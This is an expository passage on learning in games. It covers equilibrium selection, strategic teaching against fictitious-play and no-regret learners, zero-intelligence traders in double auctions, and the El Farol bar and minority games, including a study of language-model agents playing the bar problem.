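Changing how agents evaluate payoffs can also change the long-run outcome. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with (1/r) × log(average of e^(r × payoff)). A positive r gives extra weight to high payoffs and a negative r to low ones. With constant mistake rates, their formula implies that High replaces Safe as the long-run outcome once r exceeds about 0.14. At that value, a player values an even chance of 8 or 0 at about 5.07 rather than its average of 4. In the students' game,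 s1 is the long-run outcome for every r, because its best payoff is higher than s2's and its worst is no lower. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that a population split between the two actions can also be an equilibrium if agents differ in their attitudes to risk.

Imitation can also favour High. Weidenholzer reports that Robson and Vega-Redondo found this when players meet at random and copy whoever is most successful. Suppose 100 players meet in random pairs each round, and everyone copies the player who earned the most in the last round. If everyone is playing Safe and two players who choose High by mistake are paired, they earn 8 each and everyone copies them. Moving everyone away from High takes at least 50 mistakes, one in each pair, because the players in any pair without a mistake still earn 8 each.

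### How long the population takes to get there

Rarer mistakes make the prediction sharper, but the population takes longer to reach the predicted outcome. The ten students take an average of 78 periods to leave s2 at a mistake rate of 10%, and 500,000 periods at 1%. A larger population takes far longer. With 100 students and a mistake rate of 10%, at least 34 have to make a mistake in the same period, which takes about 14 billion periods on average. Weidenholzer repeats Kandori, Mailath and Rob's example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard it as inefficient, but it has too many users for independent mistakes to replace it in any reasonable time. In such cases, the starting point predicts what people will do better than stochastic stability does.

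Ellison (1993) showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait can be much shorter if people interact only with those near them. Suppose the 100 students sit in a circle and each deals only with the two next to them. Using s1 is then worthwhile if at least one neighbour uses it. If two adjacent students switch to s1 by mistake, each has a neighbour who uses it, so both keep it, and the students on either side adopt it in the next period. At a mistake rate of 10%, the chance of two adjacent mistakes in any period is about 60%. Even if nobody made further mistakes, s1 would spread from a single pair to the whole circle in about 50 periods.

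Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. If players of the High–Safe game sit in a circle, one mistake can start the spread of Safe, as long as the neighbours respond before the player corrects it. Weidenholzer calculates that leaving Safe takes at least 50 mistakes in a circle of 100, so the exponent α would have to be at least 50 to reverse the prediction, and higher in a larger circle. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi made this argument in general for actions that spread from a small group. But if players can move away from neighbours who choose Safe, they may gather where others choose High. In several models that Weidenholzer surveys, players reach the better outcome this way.

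Young's *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (2016) extends the result on waiting times to logit agents in other networks. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, suppose matching on A gives a payoff of 3, matching on B gives 2, and failing to match gives nothing. A small patch of A surrounded by B will probably disappear before it grows. To resist this, the patch must be close-knit, meaning that the whole patch and every subset of its members have a large enough share of their links inside the patch. In this game, that share must be above two fifths. A two-by-two block reaches only a quarter, but a six-by-six block reaches about 0.42 and can hold out. Young proved that if everyone belongs to a close-knit group of limited size, the expected wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the population.

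That limit can still be very high. An agent whose four neighbours all use B would lose 8 by switching to A. With β = 1, it switches about once in every 3,000 choices, and with β = 2, about once in every nine million.

The long-run outcome can also be poor. In another of Young's examples, computer A is worth 8 for its ease of use, plus 1 for each neighbour who also has it. Computer B has no value on its own but is worth 4 for each neighbour who also has it. On the grid, everyone earns 12 if all use A and 16 if all use B, but in the long run logit agents mostly use A, because each ignores the gain that its switching to B would bring to neighbours who already use B.

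### Error-prone agents on a network

Real agents keep making mistakes, so *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) keeps β fixed and studies how often logit agents all choose the risk-dominant action at the same time. Each agent decides whether to join a shared task. Joining earns 1 − θ for each neighbour who also joins and −θ for each who doesn't, where θ is the difficulty of the task. Staying out earns nothing. Joining is risk-dominant when θ is below one half.

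Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of perfect coordination rises with β and with every link added to the network. If N agents have K links each, it is at least

[1/(1 + e^(−βK(1/2 − θ)))]^N

For 14 agents and a difficulty of 0.3, this guarantees perfect coordination 90% of the time if β is at least 24.4/K. That minimum is 12.2 when each agent has two links and 1.9 when all agents are linked to each other. For a given number of links, spreading them evenly works best when the population is very large or β is very small.

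Part of this benefit arises because the model sums each agent's payoffs over its neighbours. An agent with more links has more at stake in each choice, so the logit rule makes it err less often. If agents instead responded to their average payoff per neighbour, K would drop out of the formula, and the same guarantee would require a β of 24.4 however many links they had. A designer who gives robots more links should therefore check that their payoffs grow with the number of neighbours.

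More links can also slow the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the computer game, two adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread of s1 around the circle of 100, but it takes 34 when everyone interacts with everyone. A densely linked population may therefore be more reliable once it has reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, but take far longer to get there if it starts at the other one.

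## Testing the model against an opponent who plans ahead

A model in which every agent follows the same learning rule may become less accurate once one agent notices how the others learn. To test for this, the modeller can replace one agent with a planner that knows the others' rule and tries to maximize its total payoff over the game. If the planner earns more than it would by following the rule, the rule isn't a best response to itself, and an agent that could plan would have a reason to drop it.

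In the game below, the planner chooses U or D and the learner chooses L or R. The planner's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays L | Learner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Planner plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U gives the planner a higher payoff than D whatever the learner does, and the learner's best response to U is L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore U and L, where the planner's payoff is 2. Two players who both used fictitious play would soon settle on it.

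However, the learner prefers R if it expects D more than half the time. If the planner could commit to playing D half the time and the learner responded with R, the planner would earn 3 in half the rounds and 4 in the others, an average of 3.5. This is the planner's Stackelberg payoff, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy before the other player chooses a best response.

Against a learner that uses fictitious play, the planner can build a record that has the same effect as a commitment. Suppose the learner starts with L and keeps its current action when both are equally good. The planner plays D in round one and earns 1, and the learner moves to R. The planner then alternates between U and D, so D always makes up at least half of the record and the learner stays at R. Over ten rounds, the planner earns 33 points, compared with 20 in equilibrium. Because of the opening round, its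 total is 2 points lower than if it had averaged 3.5 a round, so it averages 3.3 over ten rounds and 3.48 over 100. The learner's average falls from 1 in equilibrium to about one half.

### What teaching costs

Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up some payoff now to change how an opponent plays later. In the example the sacrifice is small, and even a player who looks only two rounds ahead would find the plan. The sacrifice is much larger if the learner already has a long record. After 100 rounds of U and L, the planner has to play D 101 times before the learner moves to R, and earns 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds. It then gains 1.5 a round on average, so it needs about 67 more rounds to recover the loss. A planner who gave up after 50 rounds of D would lose 50 and gain nothing.

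*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses the same feature of fictitious play to show that no trial of fixed length is long enough for every history. It also proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee the long-run payoff of the best fixed action against every adaptive partner, even if each action's long-run average payoff does not depend on the earlier history. The planner in this test therefore depends heavily on knowing the learner's rule.

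The learner's memory also affects what teaching can achieve. If the learner remembers only ten rounds, six rounds of D are enough to move it to R. If it best responds only to the last round, it returns to L after every U, so alternating no longer works. The planner then does best by always playing D, which earns it 3 a round.

### Why rules that always find equilibrium invite teaching

Other learning rules have the same weakness. Suppose D gave the planner 3 against L and 5 against R, with all other payoffs unchanged. D would then be dominant, and the only equilibrium would be D and R. A learning rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every game must lead the players to it. But if the rule is uncoupled, meaning that it does not use the planner's payoffs, the learner can tell this game from the original only by the planner's behaviour. A planner in the original game can therefore act as if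 D were dominant, lead the learner to R, and get 3 instead of 2.

Schipper's *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2021) turned this argument into a general theorem about a larger game, in which each player chooses a learning rule and receives its long-run payoff, averaged over all the games the two might face. No uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game is an equilibrium choice in this larger game, because a player whose opponent uses such a rule does better by teaching. In Schipper's example, based on two firms choosing how much to produce, one firm earns 13 in equilibrium and 15 by teaching. The theorem guarantees the planner, on average over these games, at least what it could earn by committing to a single action. In the U and D game, committing to a single action earns 3, and earning 3.5 requires a mixture.

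The result still holds if the rule only has to find equilibria in two-by-two games or in potential games, where fictitious play converges. It also holds for rules that lead only to correlated equilibrium. The exceptions are games where players can work out an equilibrium action from their own payoffs, such as the coordination game, where both players earn the most when both choose s1.

Schipper shows that a planner may not need to know the learner's payoffs if the learner has a finite memory and its rule does not change over time. The planner can behave as if it had each possible set of preferences in turn, see where the learner settles, and then keep behaving in whichever way was most profitable. This requires a much longer memory than the learner's, so the theorem is most worrying for models in which some agents remember far more than others.

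An opponent who plans ahead cannot mislead an agent that calculates an equilibrium from both players' payoffs and plays it whatever the opponent does. But modellers usually choose uncoupled rules, which don't use the opponent's payoffs, because they think agents don't know those payoffs.

### Planning against a no-regret learner

A learner that chooses deterministically is especially easy to exploit in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, for example, a planner who knows the learner's rule can win every round, as Nachbar argues. Multiplicative weights avoids this by randomising. With a suitable learning rate, its average loss in matching pennies is at most about 0.033 a round over 10,000 rounds, according to a bound in Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

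An opponent who plans ahead can still make some gains against a no-regret learner. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies for zero-sum games that force a common family of these learners to lose as much as the standard bounds allow, up to a constant factor. With a well-chosen learning rate, the learner's total loss grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

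In other games, the planner's advantage may not shrink. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a planner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative, whatever the planner does). In the U and D game, the planner can choose D at random 51% of the time. R is then slightly better for the learner, so it can choose L in only a vanishing share of rounds without building up regret, and the planner's average payoff approaches 3.49.

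Some no-regret rules let the planner earn even more. Deng and colleagues give an example with three actions for the learner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The planner gains when it plays Down and the learner chooses Right, but if it commits to Down more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle. If it plays Down half the time or less, its average payoff when the learner chooses Right is at most 0.

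Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The planner plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500:

| Rounds | Planner | Learner | What Left, Middle and Right would have earned by the end | Planner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

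Middle is the best response to Down, but the learner avoids it until the end because it did poorly in the first 500 rounds. The planner averages 0.9 a round. Nearly the same plan works against any mean-based rule, such as multiplicative weights. A mean-based rule rarely chooses an action whose past average is clearly below the best. Hartline reports an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take the buyer's entire gain from trade.

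The learner in this example earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes this point about the same example and argues that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily exploitable. The learner would also earn 0 if the planner committed to its Stackelberg strategy, so compared with that outcome, the planner's gain does not lower the learner's payoff. A modeller should therefore report the learner's loss separately from the planner's gain.

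### Why swap regret protects the learner

The learner did miss an opportunity, though. If it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 more points. Swap regret measures such losses. It is how much more an agent would have earned by following the best fixed list of replacements, such as Middle for every Right and no change to Left. A no-swap-regret rule drives the average to zero. (Internal regret, described earlier, allows only one replacement at a time.)

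Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can average more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. Over all the rounds in which the learner chose Right, the planner played Up and Down in some proportion. Because the learner has no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture. The planner therefore earns about what it would have earned in those rounds by committing to the mixture, which is at most its Stackelberg payoff. The same argument applies to the rounds in which the learner chose Left or Middle.

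In the example, a no-swap-regret learner that moved to Right would judge that choice by the rounds in which it played Right. The planner plays Down in all those rounds, so the learner would soon move to Middle and the plan would fail.

A no-regret learner with only two actions has no swap regret either, because replacing every L with R is the same as always playing R. A planner in the U and D game therefore cannot average more than 3.5 in the long run against any no-regret learner.

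The protection from no swap regret can be slow to take effect. Hartline describes a game in which an action that gives the planner 1 may lower the learner's payoff only slightly. If it lowers that payoff by 0.01 a round, the planner can still earn 0.5 above its Stackelberg payoff of 0 when the learner's average swap regret is 0.005. In games with private information or several moves, learners need stronger guarantees than no swap regret.

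*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that computing the planner's best strategy for the whole game against a given learner can be hard, although the Stackelberg payoff is quick to compute. So a profitable plan may exist even if a modeller's search finds none.

### When the planner does not know the learner's payoffs

In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a planner who knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. If the planner knows only that the learner has no regret, it cannot guarantee its Stackelberg payoff. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and show that for every planning method there is a no-regret rule that leaves the planner short of that payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of them. This happens because a no-regret learner has enough freedom to play without revealing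 which game it is in.

The planner can succeed if it also knows something about how the learner adjusts. Suppose the learner in the U and D game always shifts towards whichever action was better in the last round. The planner can play D with probability one half, see which way the learner moves, and then try a higher or lower probability. Each step halves the range that could contain the probability at which the learner changes direction, so ten steps narrow it to less than 0.001. The planner then commits to a mixture slightly on the profitable side. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in two-by-two games under mild conditions on the learner's payoffs. However, their planner sees the learner's probabilities. A real opponent usually sees only the actions and would need many more rounds.

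### A seller who exploits a short memory

The planner in Piccione and Rubinstein's pricing model is the seller. One buyer values the service at 6 and can use only the last three prices to predict the next, while the other values it at 4 and can use four. The seller hides the cheap days from the first buyer by repeating this sixteen-day cycle of prices:

1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 1

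Every possible run of four prices appears exactly once in the repeating cycle, so each run of three appears twice, once before a 5 and once before a 1. The buyer who remembers three prices therefore cannot tell, for example, what follows 1, 5, 5. The other buyer also remembers the price before that run, and knows that 5, 1, 5, 5 leads to 1 while 1, 1, 5, 5 leads to 5.

The buyer with the shorter memory comes every day, because the average price of 3 plus the trip cost of 3 equals what the service is worth to this buyer. When the price turns out to be 5, this buyer has already paid for the trip and still buys. The other buyer comes only when the price is 1. Over the sixteen days, the seller earns 8 × 5 from the days priced at 5 and 8 × 2 from the days priced at 1, for a total of 56, or 3.5 a day. The best constant price is 3, which attracts only the buyer with the higher value and earns 3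 a day. A constant price of 1 attracts both buyers and earns 2 a day.

Measuring the buyer's regret would not show how much it loses by having a short memory, because always staying at home would also give it an average gain of 0. If the buyer remembered a fourth price and came only on cheap days, it would gain 1 a day on average. But the seller's income would fall to 1 a day, and as Rubinstein notes, a seller facing two buyers with equal memories cannot earn more than it would by charging a constant price. The buyer would therefore benefit from its better memory only until the seller returned to charging 3.

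The scheme also requires the buyer with the shorter memory to value the service more. If the buyers swapped memories, the buyer with the lower value would never come and the other would come only on cheap days, so the same cycle would earn the seller only 0.5 a day.

### People against programmed learners

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people exploit simple learning rules without knowing what those rules are. Participants played 40 rounds of a market game against a computer program. In each round, both sides chose how much to produce, and each earned 108 minus the total quantity on every unit it produced. Once the total exceeded 109, the price stayed at zero and each unit lost 1. In equilibrium, both produce 36 and earn 1,296. If one player commits first, it produces 54, the other responds with 27, and the leader earns 1,458.

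Participants knew they were playing a program but not which of five rules it followed. The researchers added random variation to the rules so that people could not easily guess them. There were 681 first-time players, 50 of them in a laboratory where their pay depended on their profits. The others played online for a place on a high-score list. In the main online version, the average quantities were:

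| Program's rule | People's quantity | Program's quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Imitation of the more profitable side | 46.4 | 48.4 |

People earned more than every program except the imitator, though this does not mean that most of them found a profitable teaching plan. First-time players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error, while repeat players exceeded it against best response and fictitious play. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players produced at least 50 in nearly every round, which suggests that repeat players had learned to lead.

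One participant found a better plan against that program, repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42. Without the random variation, the cycle works as follows:

| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The person floods the market, which drives the program out for a round, and then profits while the program returns. The person's average payoff is 1,520, which is above the Stackelberg payoff and 2 points below the best possible cycle. This is possible because the program best responds to the last round, which does not guarantee low regret.

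The imitator was hard to exploit because it copied whichever quantity had just earned more. As long as the price exceeds the cost, the side that produces more earns more. Suppose the person produces 54 and the program 40. The person earns 756 and the program 560, so the program moves to 54 and both earn nothing. If the person then cuts production to 27, the program earns 1,458 against the person's 729 and stays at 54. People earned less than half as much against the imitator as against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. But the imitator's own profits also fell over time, so its rule kept others from getting ahead but didn't earn much.

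The size of these effects depended on pay and on the opponent. People's production averaged 42.3 in the laboratory and 48.7 online, and follow-up sessions showed that most of the difference came from the lack of performance pay online. In a similar earlier experiment with human opponents, people produced about 9% less than the equilibrium quantity, compared with 33% more in this one. People's willingness to exploit a program may therefore be weak evidence of how they treat each other.

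### Whether one player can teach a large population

The usual defence of simple learning rules is that teaching isn't worthwhile in a large, anonymous population. Suppose 1,000 planners and 1,000 learners meet at random to play the U and D game, and the learners respond to what all the planners have done. A single planner who switches to D gives up 1 point a round and changes the frequency of D among planners by only 0.1 percentage points. The defence is reasonable here, but it requires many players on both sides. As Schipper notes, one player facing a population of learners can still teach them, though perhaps more slowly. A large seller with thousands of customers is in this position.

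Local interaction can also give one player more influence. Suppose all 100 students in the circle use computer s2, and one who plans ahead switches permanently to s1. This student earns nothing in the first period instead of 2. Both neighbours then switch, and the planner earns 4 a period from then on, while s1 spreads around the circle. Schipper also describes a 1997 example by Ellison in which teaching spreads through a population of fictitious players with limited memory, and may become more effective as the population grows. A modeller who relies on a large population to limit one player's influence should therefore check who meets whom and whether behaviour can spread.

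### When imprecise learning pays

An agent can sometimes protect itself from a planner by learning less. In the U and D game, an agent that always plays L earns 1 a round, because a planner who knows this has no reason to play D. The fictitious player earns only about one half. But the agent that always plays L would earn nothing against an opponent for whom D was dominant, so its advantage depends on which opponents it meets.

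Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, studied whether evolution could favour imprecise learning. In their model, individuals differ in how precisely they learn, meaning how strongly they favour strategies with higher payoffs when they can switch. This precision evolves along with the strategies. In many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning becomes ever more precise. In the stag hunt and snowdrift games, precision can settle at a limited level, or the population can split into groups that learn with different precision. The stag hunt is a coordination game like the High–Safe game. In the snowdrift game, each of two drivers would rather the other cleared the road but would clear it alone rather than stay stuck.

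Couto and colleagues conclude that imprecise learning can arise from cognitive limits but may also evolve because it gives a strategic advantage. A modeller therefore can't assume that competition will remove imprecise learners, even if more precise learning requires no extra resources. But their model varies only how strongly individuals respond to payoffs, so it does not show that a short memory or a restricted strategy set would survive for the same reason.

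## Comparing the whole system with the fully rational prediction

Replacing one agent with a planner shows whether an individual could do better. Modellers usually also want to know how far the group's result, such as a price or an attendance figure, is from what fully rational players would produce. This gap depends heavily on the setting. Traders who choose prices at random can capture almost all the gains from trade, while agents who learn carefully from the past can do worse as a group than if they had chosen at random.

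### Making the comparison fair

The limited agents and the rational ones should play the same game with the same information. Suppose one buyer and one seller each submit a single sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, and each person knows only their own. In the best-known equilibrium, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, both hold out for a better price, so they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 50. They collect 84% of the possible gains from trade. A modeller who compared limited traders with a benchmark of 100% would blame their limits for a loss that fully rational traders also suffer. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes a proof that this loss shrinks quickly as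 traders are added.

The modeller also has to say which equilibrium is the benchmark, since many games have several, and what to measure. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) measures the loss from each decision as the most the agent could still earn from its current position minus the most it could still earn after the action it chose. Adding up these losses gives the total loss from the agent's decisions.

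The myopic agent that played against the copier in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma earned 13 of a possible 31 points. An agent that defects in round one and plays perfectly afterwards can still earn 29, so the first defection loses 2 points. Each of the next eight defections also loses 2, and the last loses nothing. These losses account for the full 18-point shortfall, even though the agent's regret is zero.

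Relaxing one restriction at a time shows which of them causes the gap, but the result depends on the starting model. Suppose a myopic agent wrongly expects its opponent to defect in every round and earns a total of 13. Correcting only its belief or adding only foresight leaves the total at 13, so neither limit seems to matter. But adding either limit to the fully rational agent reduces its total from 31 to 13. It is therefore worth both removing restrictions from the limited model and adding them to the rational one.

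### Random traders in a double auction

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of a market's success depends on intelligent traders. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price meet or cross, a trade happens at whichever price was posted first. All other offers are then cancelled. Each market had 12 traders, who knew only their own values or costs, according to Ladley (2012) in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*.

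Some markets had business students as traders. Others had "zero-intelligence" programs, which picked prices at random from 1 to 200 and neither remembered nor learned anything. The unconstrained programs could trade at a loss. The constrained ones could not bid above their value or ask for less than their cost, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reproduces their results for efficiency, the profit traders earned as a percentage of the most they could have earned together:

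| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses allowed | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders who could not make losses nearly matched the students in four markets and beat them by about 7 points in the fifth. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result, and found many errors but none that changed it.

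Sunder lists three ways a market can lose efficiency. Traders can accept unprofitable deals, fail to agree on profitable ones, or lose a deal to someone who gains less from it. The no-loss rule prevents the first kind. The second becomes rare because traders get many chances. If the buyer and seller in the sealed-price example chose prices at random without risking a loss, and had only one try, they would collect 23% of the possible gains. With unlimited tries, they would eventually trade whenever the value exceeded the cost, and collect all of the gains. The third kind remains, but in a simple model Sunder describes, it never reduces expected efficiency below about 80%, even with an unlimited number of traders who ideally would not trade.

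*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines markets in which traders cannot repeatedly draw new prices. Avoiding losses is then not enough to make the market efficient. Learning sharply improves efficiency without the redraws but slightly reduces it with them. Gode and Sunder's design allowed redraws, so there was very little room for learning to improve efficiency.

Their name for the constraint is also misleading. Gjerstad and Shachat point out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that a real budget stops a buyer from bidding more money than they have, but not from bidding more than the item is worth to them. The organisers of a market can't enforce the second limit because they don't know what the item is worth to each buyer. Following the rule is therefore a small piece of rational behaviour by the traders, and the first two rows of the table show how much difference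 it makes.

### Efficient trade at the wrong prices

The random traders look much less like rational ones when compared on price. Gode and Sunder reported that prices moved towards equilibrium during each trading day. This happens because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first, which leaves a narrower range of possible prices for the rest. But the traders learn nothing, so the next day starts with the same wide range. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that used past offers to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted.

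Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that a modeller can predict the difference from the probabilities. For example, suppose every seller has a cost of 100, every buyer has a value of 200, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between rational sellers would push the price down to 100. Random sellers ask for anything from 100 to 200, so trades can take place above the equilibrium price but not below it, whereas in a symmetric market the errors in each direction roughly cancel out. If each random bid meets one random asking price, and the trade takes place at whichever came first, the average price is 150.

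*Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that individual profits were further from their equilibrium levels with the constrained random traders than with people. Cliff and Bruten designed slightly more capable traders, which raise or lower their profit margins in response to recent offers and trades. In some markets, their design reduced the typical distance from equilibrium profits by a factor of about ten.

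Random trading can also be a poor strategy even when the market is highly efficient. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes experiments in which learning traders outperformed random ones, both when half the traders were learners and when only one was. But smarter traders can make the market as a whole less efficient. In a 1990 tournament, the winning program waited while others bargained, then took the deal when bids and asking prices were close. It earned the most in a mixed population. When successful programs could spread, it became the majority and efficiency fell, because too few traders were left to bargain.

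### The bar problem

Random traders can do well partly because a buyer and a seller both gain from finding each other. In a problem that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994, some people can succeed only if others choose differently. Every week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if no more than 60 come. They know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. For example, if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes.

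Any arrangement in which exactly 60 people go is an equilibrium, because the 60 enjoy themselves and anyone who joined them would make the bar too crowded. In another equilibrium, each person goes with the same probability, close to 0.6, and attendance has a standard deviation of about 5.

Arthur's agents each have several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and follow whichever has been most accurate. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the resulting attendance as near the threshold on average, with significant fluctuations. A correct average is a weak test because people who went at random 60% of the time would also produce it. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) cites a proof that fast learning can make attendance chaotic while its average still matches equilibrium.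 The size of the fluctuations is a better measure because empty seats and overcrowded evenings are both losses.

### How the minority game works

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler model in 1997. An odd number of agents, N, choose between two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Each agent starts with a few lookup tables, usually two, drawn at random from all the tables over the last m results. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, describes a round in these steps:

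1. Every agent sees which side won in each of the last m rounds.
2. Each agent looks up this record in whichever of its tables has the highest score, and chooses the side that the table gives. It breaks ties at random.
3. The smaller side wins.
4. Every table that gave the winning side gains a point and every other table loses one, whether or not its owner used it.

The usual measure of waste is the average squared difference between the sizes of the two sides, divided by N. It is 1 if everyone tosses a coin, and 1/N in the best case, when the sides always differ by one agent. For a given number of tables per agent, it depends only on the ratio 2^m/N, which compares the number of possible records with the number of agents. With 301 agents and two tables each, the results are:

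| Memory length m | 2^m/N | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | Much larger than with coin tosses |
| 7 | 0.43 | Smaller than with coin tosses, and close to the minimum |
| 15 | 109 | About the same as with coin tosses |

Moro explains this pattern by how similar the agents' tables are. Although there are 2^(2^m) possible tables, only about 2^m of them are completely different from each other. When there are far more than 2^m agents, many agents' best tables are alike, so they choose the same side as a crowd and lose. With a moderate memory, a crowd following one table often faces a similar number of agents following the opposite table, and the two groups balance. With a very long memory, the tables have so little in common that the agents effectively choose independently.

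The number of agents matters for the same reason. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* reports that the typical difference between the two sides grows in proportion to N when the memory length m is 3, and to the square root of N when m is 16. Quadrupling the number of agents therefore quadruples the difference with the short memory but only doubles it with the long one.

A modeller who measured predictability instead of waste could reach the opposite conclusion. Below a ratio of about 0.34, which with a memory of seven rounds means more than about 380 agents, the last m results contain no information about which side will win next. The market then looks efficient in the sense that nobody can profit from its history, yet the crowd wastes the most when the ratio is far below that level.

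These results are not really about learning from history. Andrea Cavagna replaced the true record with a random one that all agents saw, and the size of the fluctuations stayed the same. The agents still have to react to the same signal and score their tables against actual results, but the signal doesn't have to be true. Changing m therefore changes two things at once, how much agents remember and how varied their tables are, and Cavagna's test shows that the variety determines the waste. (The record does matter for timing, since the regular cycles in attendance that appear with short memories vanish when the record is random.)

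### How rational agents play the same game

In a single round of the minority game, any split in which the two sides differ by one agent is an equilibrium. With 301 agents, for example, anyone on the side with 151 who switched would turn the other side into the majority and still lose. The learners ignore the effect of their own switch when they score their tables. Suppose an agent on the side with 151 has an unused table whose entry for that round was the other side. The table gains a point because that side won with 150 agents, but if the agent had used the table, that side would have had 151 and lost. Agents therefore overrate the tables they are not using and switch too often.

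In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina corrected the agents' failure to account for their own influence by giving a small bonus to the table an agent has just used. With the full correction, learning leads to a Nash equilibrium among agents who are still limited to their own tables, and fluctuations fall as more agents join. When there are many agents, even a tiny bonus reduces fluctuations substantially, although no single agent has much effect on the total. The error thus causes much of the waste, and correcting it leaves the agents' memory and strategy sets as limited as before. The benchmark is still not unique, because the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, according to *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*.

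Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, remove most of the limits. Their agents can randomise, know how many people chose each side, and maximise a discounted sum of future payoffs. Under ordinary Nash equilibrium, nobody wants to move once the sides differ by one agent, so the agents on the larger side could keep losing forever. Sasidevan and Dhar instead assume that agents in the same position reason alike and choose the same probability of switching. If the agents care mainly about the next round, they choose at random. If they care enough about later rounds, winners stay and losers switch with some probability, which is a form of win-stay lose-shift.

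Sasidevan and Dhar also mention that, among the original learners, a small group that always uses its lowest-scoring table earns more on average than everyone else in some versions of the game. In those versions, the usual rule is not a best response to itself, and an agent can do better without sophisticated planning.

### A benchmark can make agents look worse than they are

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models play versions of the bar problem. Small models overloaded the bar in 53.8% of rounds and large ones in 72.5%, though Mori and Johnson caution that the comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled. Both rates are higher than if each agent had gone with probability C/N, where C is the bar's capacity and N is the number of agents. This random rule overloads the bar 25.9% of the time with three agents and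 one place, and 31.25% with four agents and two places.

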